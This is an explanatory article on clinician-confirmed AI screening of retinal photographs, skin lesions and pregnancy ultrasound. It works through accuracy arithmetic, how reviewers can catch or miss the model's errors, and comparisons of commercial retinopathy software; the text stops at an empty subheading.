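# Clinician-confirmed AI screening for diabetic eye disease, skin cancer and pregnancy ultrasound

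## What is clinician-confirmed screening?

In clinician-confirmed screening, a computer model reads a medical image first, and a clinician reviews some or all of the model's results before those results determine what happens to the patient. A nurse, technician, photographer or midwife takes the image. The model, which has learned from labelled images to separate diseased from healthy ones, either flags a case as possible disease or clears it as free of the disease in question. Health services and researchers have adopted, tested or proposed versions of this design for retinal photographs of people with diabetes, close-up photographs of suspicious skin lesions, and ultrasound in pregnancy.

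Most images in such services show nothing wrong, and clinicians qualified to read them are scarce. Having software read the images first lets clinicians spend their time on the cases that need them. However, some of the software's mistakes may reach patients, which the confirmation step is meant to prevent.

### The three uses

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, usually causes no symptoms until a late stage, when treatment is much less effective. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that early detection and timely treatment can prevent blindness in 95% of people whose retinopathy threatens their sight. Screening looks for referable diabetic retinopathy, meaning damage serious enough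 to need a specialist's assessment. Tanzania has only 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, against a global average of 31.7 (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*). In England the problem is volume, as graders must read over 12 million retinal images a year (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*).

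Skin services look for melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma among lesions that are mostly harmless. Melanoma is far easier to cure before it spreads. In the NHS, a GP sees the patient first and refers suspicious lesions to an urgent pathway, which should diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, links the dermatology backlog to limited staff and notes that urgent cancer referrals can delay appointments for people with painful inflammatory skin conditions. WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020) uses "screening" only for testing people without symptoms and "early diagnosis" for services aimed at people with symptoms, so these skin services strictly offer early diagnosis. The sequence of image, model and clinician is much the same as in screening, but the patients are more likely to have the disease.

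Pregnancy ultrasound is mostly used to find out how far along the pregnancy is, which way the fetus is lying, how much it weighs, and whether there is more than one, rather than to detect disease. A woman carrying twins or a breech baby may need to give birth in a hospital, and her midwife needs to know in time to arrange it. Global Health Labs' *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025), a presentation by a developer working with the Gates Foundation, describes a district of Malawi with one ultrasound system for 800,000 people and reports that only 25% of Kenyan mothers get even one scan. The developer's answer is the blind sweep, in which a nurse or midwife moves the probe over the abdomen in a fixed pattern, without looking at or interpreting the picture, and a model analyses the video.

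### One patient's path

Suppose a woman with diabetes comes to a clinic in northern Tanzania for an eye check. Under the trial protocol that Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues describe, a medical photographer puts a drop in each eye, waits half an hour for the pupils to widen, and takes two photographs of each retina. One centres on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

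The images then have to be good enough to read. A cataract can hide the retina from the camera, and a small pupil can spoil the picture. An image too poor for the model or a human reader to judge is called ungradable, which does not mean the eye is free of disease. The photographer can try again, and if that fails the patient needs a different examination. In the English programme's published pathway, *Diabetic eye screening (DES)*, people with ungradable images of both eyes go on to slit-lamp biomicroscopy, in which a clinician examines the eye through a microscope. Rudnicka and colleagues, who tested eight commercial models on London screening images, counted unassessable images and technical failures as positive results, because a person would have to find out what had gone wrong.

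The model typically computes a score from a readable image, with a higher score where disease is more likely. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged. This should be done before the service opens, using different images from those used to judge the result. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, a Korean study, set its thresholds on a separate set of images, aiming to flag 99% of diseased cases, and did not change them afterwards. The frontline worker may never see a score. The software in Tanzania, for example, returns "Referable" or "Non-referable" after a few seconds.

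If the service has a confirmation step that covers this patient's result, a clinician now looks at the photographs. In eye screening, this reviewer is often a trained grader rather than a doctor, working in another building on another day. The reviewer accepts the model's result or replaces it with a different one. Knowing the model's result beforehand can sway the reviewer's judgement, a problem known as automation bias. The patient then gets a referral to a specialist or an invitation to the next screening round.

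If patients have to go home and wait for a clinician to confirm their result, fewer of them may see a specialist. In the older Tanzanian service, an eye doctor in training graded the photographs later, and patients got their results by text or telephone after some weeks. Only about 40% of those referred went to the eye clinic. A trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals gave half of them the model's result on the spot, with face-to-face counselling. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's news report *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), 35.9% of those with referable disease in that group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% under the standard service. The trial cannot separate the effect of a fast result from that of counselling in person, and it was not designed to be large enough to show whether patients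 kept more of their sight.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a service screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence, the share of the screened group with the disease, is 10%. The model sorts them like this:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The 10 people with the disease whom the model cleared are false negatives, and the 180 people without it whom the model flagged are false positives.

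Predictive values measure how likely a patient's result is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, here 90 of 270, or 33%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are healthy, here 720 of 730, or 98.6%.

Lowering the threshold finds more disease but also causes more false alarms. If the model now flagged 95 of the 100 people with disease, it might also flag 270 of the 900 without it. Sensitivity would rise to 95% and specificity would fall to 70%. The model would find five more patients, but clinicians or clinics would have to deal with 90 more false alarms.

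In this arithmetic, changing the prevalence doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, but it changes the predictive values a great deal. If only 20 people in 1,000 have the disease, the original model flags 18 of them along with 196 healthy people, and its positive predictive value drops from 33% to about 8%. For this reason, WHO warns that the same test gives different results in different populations. A high negative predictive value can be misleading when disease is rare. In this population, a model that cleared everyone would have a negative predictive value of 98% without finding a single case. Sensitivity is therefore the first figure to check when the concern is missed disease.

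All these figures depend on knowing who really has the disease. Researchers decide this using a reference standard, the examination or expert verdict they treat as the truth, which can usually be disputed. For the Tanzanian trial, two experienced graders from the English programme label every image and a third settles disagreements; an ungradable image counts as referable. Rudnicka and colleagues instead used the final grade that patients received in routine London screening. Most images that the first human grader there called normal never had a second reading, so the reference standard for those is that grader's own opinion. The researchers acknowledge that this biases their comparison in favour of human first graders. Sensitivities from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

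Sensitivity is also uncertain when few people in a study have the condition, because it is calculated only from them. Global Health Labs tested its fetal position model on 784 examinations, but only 89 showed a fetus that was not head-down. The reported sensitivity of 90% is based on those 89, so three more misses would lower it by over three percentage points.

Models that do the same job also perform differently. On the same London images, the eight systems' sensitivity for referable retinopathy ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and they flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of cases with no visible retinopathy.

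### Why screening is not diagnosis

A screening programme tests people who seem well, most of whom are, whereas a diagnostic clinic tries to explain a problem someone already has. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the screening test to a sieve: most people pass through, and those who remain are offered further investigation. People who pass through have a low chance of having the disease, but they may still have it.

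The two kinds of error therefore have different consequences. A healthy person who is flagged may face weeks of worry, a long journey and an unnecessary examination, but that examination can correct the mistake. People with disease who are cleared go home without being examined. In the example above, ten of the 730 people sent home have the disease, and nothing distinguishes them from the other 720. WHO notes that people with a negative result may ignore important symptoms later, and early retinopathy has no symptoms.

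How soon a missed case can be caught depends on the service. English eye screening invites people back after 12 months, or after 24 months if their last two results were clear. Retinopathy often progresses slowly enough for the next screening to catch a missed case in time. The NHS skin pathway has no next round, and a patient with a benign result leaves with written advice on what to watch for. In pregnancy, there are only months to correct an error, and where scans are hard to get, there may be no second scan.

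*The pros and cons of screening*, another government guide, points out that incorrect results quickly add up when a programme tests many people. England's eye screening programme held over 2.2 million appointments in the year to March 2018, so one missed case per thousand appointments would have meant about 2,200 missed cases that year.

A cleared result also covers only the conditions the model was built to find. The software in Tanzania detects referable retinopathy but does not refer people for other blinding conditions such as glaucoma. Cleland and colleagues point out that a human grader looking at the same photograph would typically pick these up, but that check is lost whenever no person opens the image.

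### Five ways to place the clinician

The form of confirmation that requires the least work from clinicians has them review only flagged cases, and a cleared result takes effect without review. The Korean study tested this arrangement. Scotland's eye screening programme also uses it, with software sending human graders any images that show signs of retinopathy or can't be graded. The automated mode of DERM, a skin-lesion model made by Skin Analytics, works the same way. A benign label leads to discharge, while an NHS dermatologist reviews lesions labelled as cancer or pre-cancer.

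A service can instead have the clinician check only the cleared cases and let flagged patients go on to specialist care. In the NHS skin service's "second read", a dermatologist checks lesions that DERM has classified as benign before the patient is discharged. NHS dermatologists already review flagged lesions to plan what happens next, so a dermatologist reviews both groups, but at different points and for different reasons.

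A proposal for English eye screening would have people review all flagged and ungradable cases plus a random 10% of cleared ones. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) finds enough evidence to trial this plan inside the service, but not yet to adopt it. The random sample is chiefly quality control. It can reveal that a model is missing disease, but it doesn't directly help patients in the other 90% of cleared cases.

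In another arrangement, the clinician reads every case with the model's result in view. For example, Moleanalyzer pro, a product for pigmented skin lesions, gives the clinician extra information for deciding whether to take a biopsy. This design saves the least labour and is the most exposed to automation bias.

Finally, in autonomous use, no clinician reviews any result before it takes effect. In the Tanzanian trial, for example, the photographer passed the model's result and referral advice straight to the patient. IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI medical device that the US Food and Drug Administration approved, was also for retinopathy. Global Health Labs' blind-sweep design doesn't show the nurse or midwife a conventional ultrasound picture, so she would have nothing to check the model's answer against.

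The word "autonomous" can mislead, because a Tanzanian patient with a referable result still sees an eye doctor if she reaches the clinic. But no clinician checks the result before she travels. When the model clears a patient, its result stands until the next screening, both in autonomous use and when clinicians review only flagged cases.

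## Which of the model's errors can the clinician catch?

A clinician can correct the model's errors only in the cases they review. If they review only the cases the model flags, they can dismiss false alarms and prevent unnecessary referrals, but they can't find patients whose disease the model missed. The reverse is true if they review only the cases the model clears.

### Reviewing only flagged cases

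When clinicians review only flagged cases, a patient gets a referral only if the model and the clinician both judge the image positive. For people with the disease, this gives:

pathway sensitivity = model's sensitivity × share of true flags the clinician keeps

The same reasoning applies to healthy people. Their false positive rate is the share of them who test positive, or 100% minus the specificity:

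pathway false positive rate = model's false positive rate × share of false flags the clinician keeps

Neither share can be more than 100%, so neither product can exceed the model's own figure. However skilled the clinician is, the confirmation step can therefore only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged, and only raise specificity or leave it unchanged. Statisticians call this way of combining two tests the AND rule. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that it cannot increase sensitivity compared with a single test.

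Suppose a service screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 have the disease, using a model with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. These figures are invented but realistic. In an Oslo pilot (*Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI Grading*, 2025), a commercial system had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 83.0% for referable retinopathy.

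The model flags 460 of the 500 people with the disease and misses 40. It also flags 15% of the 9,500 healthy people, or 1,425. The clinician reviews the 1,885 flagged cases, three-quarters of which are false alarms. If the clinician keeps 90% of the true flags and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the service refers 414 people with the disease and about 142 without it.

Specificity has risen from 85% to 98.5%, but sensitivity has fallen from 92% to 82.8%. Of the 86 people whose disease now goes undetected, the model missed 40 and the clinician, despite being right nine times out of ten, dismissed 46. Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 people the service sorts correctly, rises from 85% to 98%, so reporting only accuracy would make the service seem much improved even though it misses more than twice as many patients.

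In return, about 1,280 healthy people avoid a referral, or 28 for every patient the clinician wrongly dismisses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a delay does and how many patients the specialist clinic can see. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, note that requiring both readers to agree may improve accuracy when disease is rare, because it reduces false alarms. But accuracy counts a missed patient and a false alarm as equally bad, which few screening services would accept.

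A service can recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the model's threshold. If the model flagged 98% of people with disease at a specificity of 70%, the clinician would keep 441 true flags instead of 414, but would have to review 3,340 cases. Even if the model flagged every patient with disease, pathway sensitivity could not exceed 90%, because the clinician dismisses one true flag in ten. Clinicians may dismiss a larger share when the disease is borderline. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, an ophthalmologist re-read 328 referrals that Spanish GPs had overruled as mild disease and judged 306 of them referable.

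Doshi and Shah (2026), in *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, measured the same trade-off with a larger model in the clinician's place. A small model flagged 295 of 298 referable retinal images in a public test set and sent them on, along with its false alarms. When the larger model could cancel referrals, it cancelled 12 correct ones. Sensitivity fell from 99.0% to 95.0%, while specificity rose from 84.4% to 92.2%. Doshi and Shah preferred a "safety floor", under which the larger model could grade the severity of a flagged image but not clear it. A service could likewise let its clinicians set the urgency of a referral but not cancel it, which would keep every true flag and every false alarm.

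### Reviewing cleared cases

Suppose instead that flagged patients go straight to a specialist and the clinician reviews all 8,115 cleared cases. If the clinician finds 70% of the 40 missed patients, the service gains 28 and now finds 488 of the 500. Sensitivity rises to 97.6%. The formula is:

pathway sensitivity = model's sensitivity + (model's miss rate × share of misses the clinician finds)

A positive reading from either the model or the clinician is now enough for a referral (the OR rule). This can only raise sensitivity, but it lowers specificity because the clinician will refer some healthy people whom the model had correctly cleared. Referring 1% of those correctly cleared would add 81 false referrals to the model's 1,425.

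The drawback of reviewing every cleared case is the workload. It takes more than four times as many reads as reviewing every flagged case, and the clinician reads about 290 images for each patient found. The model then saves only 19% of the reading.

Reviewing a random 10% of cleared cases takes much less work, about 812 reads. However, the sample would contain only about 4 of the 40 missed patients, and the clinician would find about 3 of them. That is as many per read as in a full review, but nobody would check the other 36 or so missed patients. Four misses are also too few to estimate the model's miss rate reliably.

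The table applies the same assumptions to each arrangement. A "read" is one clinician looking at one person's images.

| What the clinician reviews | Reads | Patients found | Patients missed | False referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (autonomous use) | 0 | 460 | 40 | 1,425 |
| All flagged cases | 1,885 | 414 | 86 | 142 |
| All cleared cases | 8,115 | 488 | 12 | 1,506 |
| A random 10% of cleared cases | 812 | 463 | 37 | 1,433 |
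| All flagged cases and 10% of cleared cases | 2,697 | 417 | 83 | 151 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 442 | 58 | 223 |

In this example, having the clinician review every case finds fewer patients than the model does alone. The clinician catches 28 of the 40 patients the model missed but dismisses 46 of the 460 it correctly flagged. Because a sensitive model produces far more true flags than misses, a low rate of wrong dismissals can outweigh a high rate of caught misses. Dismissing 6% of the true flags would cancel out the benefit of finding 70% of the misses. Full review improves sensitivity only if the clinician is much more reluctant to overturn a flag than a negative result.

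The value of a confirmation step also depends on what it replaces. If the model's results don't sway the clinician, the clinician would also find 442 patients by reading every case without a model, as in the older service. Reviewing only flagged cases finds 28 fewer patients but requires 81% fewer reads. The Korean study, *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, made this comparison with retina specialists. Their sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy fell from 91.7% to 88.4% when they saw only flagged photographs, but they had to read only 7.3% to 8.0% of the images.

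### Errors that the clinician and the model share

In the example, the clinician recognises disease in 90% of the patients the model flagged but only 70% of those it missed. Services seldom know these two figures separately and are more likely to know the clinician's average sensitivity, which here is 442 out of 500, or 88.4%. Someone who applied that average to the 40 missed patients would expect the clinician to find 35 of them, but the clinician would find only 28.

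Multiplying average miss rates underestimates how many patients the model and the clinician will both miss, because the patients whom the model misses tend to have disease that is hard to see. Suppose that 400 of the 500 people have obvious disease and 100 have faint signs. Two readers who never communicate each miss 2% of the obvious cases and 32% of the faint ones, for a total of 40 people, or 8%. Multiplying 8% by 8% gives about 3 people missed by both readers, but the actual number is about 10, nearly all of them faint cases.

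Statisticians call two readers' results conditionally dependent when, among people who all have the disease, one result helps to predict the other. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree in this way, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first and less sensitive among those who tested negative.

The same thing happens outside medicine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. Versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

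Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. Their subject is language models that check each other's work, but the mathematics holds for any two readers. If one reader misses a share *a* of the diseased cases and the other misses a share *b*, then:

share missed by both = *ab* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two readers' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. In the screening example, the model misses 8% and the clinician misses 11.6% on average. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 5 of the same patients. They actually miss 12 of the same patients, which implies a correlation of 0.17, so even a weak correlation can more than double the shared misses. The rate of shared errors cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. For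 readers with error rates of 10% and 5%, Gorbett and colleagues calculate that it can range from 0.5% if the errors are independent to 5% if the first reader makes all of the second's errors.

The effect of shared errors depends on which cases clinicians review. When they review only the cases the model flags, combined sensitivity depends little on how many patients both miss. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the lower limit as the sum of the two sensitivities minus 100%, which is 80.4% here. The upper limit is the clinician's own sensitivity, 88.4%. Shared misses raise combined sensitivity slightly, because more of the clinician's errors fall on patients the model has already missed. When clinicians review the cases the model clears, the overlap almost entirely determines how many of the model's misses they catch. With the same two sensitivities,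 the clinician could catch all 40 missed patients or none of them.

The model and the clinician can also raise false alarms about the same people. In the example, the model wrongly flags 15% of all healthy people, and the clinician wrongly suspects disease in 2.35%. If these errors were independent, there would be about 33 false referrals. The actual figure is 142, because a healthy eye that looks diseased can mislead both the model and the clinician.

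### How much the errors overlap in practice

For retinal photographs, the best evidence comes from Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*. They combined a model's results with readings that retina specialists had made without seeing those results, and decided each case by a majority of three. The specialists corrected 90% to 97% of the model's 72 false alarms for diabetic retinopathy, but only 46% to 54% of its 37 misses.

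Two specialists had to outvote the model to correct a miss, which is a stricter test than most confirmation steps. Even so, if each specialist finds about 92% of cases, as in the Korean triage study, two reading independently should have agreed on about 84% of the misses. Fewer were corrected, which suggests that the model was missing images that specialists also find hard. The study was retrospective, and two of its four authors work for the model's maker.

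In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five neural networks on a public collection of skin images and found 823 images that all five misdiagnosed. They would have expected at most three if the errors had fallen at random. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had got right. The dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma was 90% on the images the networks had got right and 53% on those the networks had misdiagnosed.

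The easy set contained only ten melanomas, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Not every network error was a missed cancer, since confusing one cancer with another also counted as an error. Poor photographs explain part of the overlap, as blurred images were more common in the difficult group. However, the gap remained even though Cino and colleagues had already excluded images that the dermatologists judged too poor.

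*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) examined 729 cancers in women whose earlier mammograms two radiologists had reported as normal. An expert panel judged that the radiologists had missed about a quarter of the cancers. Some of the others were also visible on the earlier images, but only as signs that did not call for action. The better of two models detected 83% of the missed cancers and 90% of the rest. Amoei and colleagues describe this as a blind spot that the model and the radiologists partly share.

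The 83% may overestimate the share of cancers a model would have caught at the time. The same model detected about 89% of the cancers that the panel could not see on the earlier mammograms even with hindsight. This suggests that it was run on the later images, on which radiologists had found the disease.

Errors can overlap heavily in other fields too. Campagner and colleagues compiled a study in which endoscopists judged videos of bowel lesions before seeing a model's answer. The endoscopist and the model were both wrong in 1,371 of 10,580 readings, about twice as many as if their errors were independent. Repeating the same test is an extreme case. In data that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, a repeat stool test would have raised sensitivity for bowel cancer from 90% to 99% if the two tests' errors were independent. Sensitivity stayed at 90% because the repeat test missed the same cancer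 as the first, although there were only ten cancers in all.

The overlap is sometimes smaller. In a 2020 survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, dermatologists and a model were both wrong in about 8% of cases, compared with the roughly 6% expected if their errors had been independent.

Since the overlap varies so much, Amoei and colleagues propose that each site measure it before adopting a model. They propose this for language models, but it would work just as well for images. Clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and evaluators sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In their invented example, clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. If the site instead found 1.5%, about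 twice as many, it would have reason not to count on the clinician as an independent check.

Such an audit measures how much the errors of readers who work separately overlap. Showing the clinician the model's answer can increase that overlap. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), for example, readers who saw the model's output accepted 70% of its false negatives.

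### How prevalence changes the example

If *p* is the prevalence, the share of people whom the model flags is:

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Doshi and Shah use this formula to estimate how many images would go on to their larger model. The table applies it to the invented service, with the model and the clinician as accurate as before.

| Prevalence | Flagged cases to review | Found after review | Missed after review | Reads of cleared cases per patient rescued |
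|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,577 | 83 | 17 | 1,504 |
| 5% | 1,885 | 414 | 86 | 290 |
| 20% | 3,040 | 1,656 | 344 | 62 |

When disease is rare, clinicians spend most of their time on false alarms. At 1% prevalence, 94% of the patients the model flags are healthy, and clinicians have to read about 1,500 cleared cases to find one missed patient. At 20% prevalence, they find one every 62 reads, so reviewing cleared cases makes far more sense in a clinic for high-risk patients than in a programme for everyone with diabetes.

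*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) describes a real service with low prevalence, where only 25 of 1,051 patients had referable disease. The software flagged 271 people, including all 25. Its only errors in identifying referable disease were therefore about 246 false alarms, which a clinician confirming the flags would have had to dismiss. However, with so few diseased patients, the software's true sensitivity could be as low as 86%.

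The table also assumes that accuracy stays the same as prevalence changes. It may not, because where fewer people have the disease, cases may also be milder and so harder for both the model and the clinician to see.

### How ungradable images change the example

So far, the example has assumed that every image is readable. In Scottish screening of people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, 7.6% had an ungradable image and no recorded slit-lamp result, according to *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012). Suppose 800 of the 10,000 people have ungradable images, and 40 of those 800 (5%) have the disease. Among the other 9,200, the model and the clinician together find 381 of the 460 people with the disease.

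If the service examines all 800 in person and finds all 40, it detects 421 of the 500, a sensitivity of 84.2%. It also examines 760 people who turn out to be healthy. If the software instead grades every poor image and clears these patients, the service finds only 381 of the 500, or 76.2%. A researcher who left the ungradable images out of the calculation would report 381 of 460, or 82.8%. This is the same sensitivity as a service with perfect photographs would have, so it would not reflect the 40 patients at all.

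An ungradable image is weak evidence of whether the patient has the disease. Of 3,567 people in the Scottish data whose first images were ungradable, 61.6% had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10.0% had retinopathy, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) followed up 799 patients in an American programme who had a full eye examination because their images were ungradable. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

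Models also differ in which images they reject. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024) tested them on the same 1,248 photographs from a handheld camera. Five rejected between 0.6% and 28.2% of the images as ungradable, and the other 16 reported none. Software that grades every image may clear a patient whose photograph is unreadable, and a clinician who reviews only flagged cases would never see that photograph.

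## How is it built into diabetic eye screening?

A screening service must decide whether the photographs of each eye are good enough to read and whether they show disease. The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain built a system, NaIA-RD, that uses separate models for these two decisions. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes how the system handles a patient's images from camera to result.

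### From photographs to a result

A nurse photographs each eye without dilating the pupil, usually once centred on the macula and once on the optic disc. Difficult eyes may need several attempts. The nurse also measures the pressure inside the eye and sends patients with high pressure straight to an ophthalmologist, whatever the photographs show.

Three neural networks then process the images. A field classifier identifies which part of the retina each photograph covers and selects the ones closest to the two standard views. A quality classifier passes the macula-centred photograph if at least 80% of the retina in view is visible. A disease classifier checks both photographs for anything worse than microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark the mildest stage of retinopathy.

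The system proposes a referral if the disease classifier is positive on either photograph or if the quality classifier rejects the macula-centred one as ungradable. The disease classifier runs even on rejected photographs, because one visible haemorrhage in a poor image is enough to justify referral. The system never checks the quality of the disc-centred photograph when it has both, so blur alone in that photograph doesn't trigger a referral.

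The disease and quality classifiers each produce a probability. The threshold is 0.1 for disease and 0.5 for an ungradable image. The developers chose the thresholds that gave the highest average of sensitivity and specificity on a set of validation images. On those images, the disease classifier had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 95.9%, and the quality classifier detected 85.8% of the ungradable photographs. This method gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas the Korean triage study prioritized sensitivity.

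A doctor might be puzzled by a proposal to refer someone with a 10% probability of disease, so the system rescales the probability *p* to put the threshold *t* at 0.5:

if *p* is above *t*: score = 0.5 × (1 + (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*))

otherwise: score = 0.5 × *p* / *t*

The system converts a 5% probability of disease to a score of 0.25, 10% to 0.5, and 55% to 0.75. It does the same for image quality and reports the higher of the two scores. A doctor who took a disease score of 0.5 to mean a 50% chance of disease would overestimate the risk fivefold.

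Before the hospital adopted the system, three ophthalmologists labelled 489 eyes. The system had a sensitivity of 92.5% and a specificity of 92.4% when measured against their majority verdict on whom to refer. The evidence for the quality check is weaker. Only 15 of the eyes were ungradable, and the system identified 8 of them. On two public image collections, it flagged 100% and 87% of the ungradable photographs but also rejected 38% and 14% of the readable ones.

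### Who reads first, and who reads next

In Navarre, a GP reviews every patient's photographs alongside the AI system's proposal, and an ophthalmologist reads the cases the GP refers. National programmes arrange their readers differently.

England does not use software for grading. A primary grader reads every patient's images and grades the retinopathy as absent, background (mild), pre-proliferative or proliferative, in which fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. The grader also records any maculopathy (damage at the macula). Maculopathy and the two more severe grades of retinopathy count as referable.

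A secondary grader re-reads the images with background or pre-proliferative retinopathy or maculopathy, plus a random 10% of the normal ones, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. Only one person reads the other 90% of normal images. Proliferative and ungradable cases go straight to a referral outcome grader, who confirms what care the patient needs.

Scotland has used a program called iGradingM as its first reader since 2011, and up to three levels of human graders read the images it doesn't clear. Portugal also uses software for the first reading. Singapore has a single, centralised level of human reading. According to the Navarre developers' 2025 account, it was piloting SELENA+, which fully automates the first reading.

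| Service | Photographs of each eye | First reader | What people read next |
|---|---|---|---|
| England now | Two, pupils dilated | Primary grader | Images with retinopathy, ungradable images and 10% of normal ones |
| England as proposed | Two, pupils dilated | Software | Flagged and ungradable images and 10% of cleared ones |
| Scotland | One, pupils dilated only if needed | Software | Flagged and ungradable images |
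| Navarre | Usually two, pupils not dilated | Software, with a GP reading every case | Images the GP refers |

In a 2024 Scottish study, human readers removed most of the software's false alarms but did not recover the images it had missed. The UK National Screening Committee reports that Fleming and colleagues used 743 images, deliberately including many difficult ones. Of these, 583 showed retinopathy or were ungradable. The software flagged 542 of the 583 and raised 61 false alarms. After the human readers had finished, 541 correct flags and 16 false alarms remained.

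The readers removed 45 false alarms and wrongly overruled one correct flag, a far better ratio than in the previous section's invented example. But they had no chance to catch the 41 images that the software wrongly cleared. In a quality assurance exercise, human graders who read the images without software had a sensitivity of 95.8%, compared with 92.8% for the whole software-led pathway. Both figures count mild retinopathy as disease, so many of the missed cases may not have needed a referral.

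The proposal before the UK committee would replace England's primary grader with software and leave the later steps unchanged. In principle, a secondary grader who disagreed with a flag would send the images to arbitration, so no single reader could cancel the flag. The committee's review also describes a more cautious version in which the software filters images before the primary grader sees them. Flagged patients' images would still go through all the current human readers, but the service would save less labour.

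### How accurate is the software?

The largest comparison comes from the North East London screening programme. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies to submit their systems, and eight took part. The researchers ran each system on two years of images, covering 202,886 screening visits by 126,365 people, and did not show the companies the human grades.

The table uses each system's main threshold. The systems look for any retinopathy, so some false flags are for people with mild disease who don't need a referral.

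| First reader | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | People without referable disease flagged | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| Human primary grader | 94.6% | 95.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
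| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

The choice of product therefore makes a large difference to both patients and graders. Among the 24,479 visits with referable disease, EyeArt failed to flag about 440 and MONA about 3,870. But secondary graders would read only about 31% of visits with MONA, compared with 54% with EyeArt and 76% with NEC, including the random 10% of cleared cases.

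Most of the missed cases were milder. Three-quarters of the referable cases were background retinopathy with maculopathy, and the systems' sensitivity for these ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. For pre-proliferative disease it was at least 96.7%. Rudnicka and colleagues also followed 18,887 referable cases in people who still had good vision. Depending on the system, the software had cleared 5 to 24 patients who were later urgently referred to hospital. Most of the other missed patients had their next check in a local imaging clinic within six months.

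Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as primary graders on pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. That comparison favours the software, because a system succeeded by flagging any retinopathy at all, whereas the human grader had to call the disease referable. In the English pathway, a grader who reports even mild retinopathy sends the images to a second reader, so a more serious case graded as mild is still reviewed. If graders are also credited for reporting any retinopathy, they picked up 99.4% of pre-proliferative and 98.4% of proliferative cases, and only EyeArt and NEC did better on both. However, the London reference standard is biased in favour of the human graders.

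The human graders also knew how well each patient could see, which the systems did not use. When the researchers added a rule that flagged anyone with vision of 6/12 or worse, the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 84% to 87%. The smallest share of visits flagged also rose, from 23% to 35%, so graders would have much more to read.

#### Differences between patients

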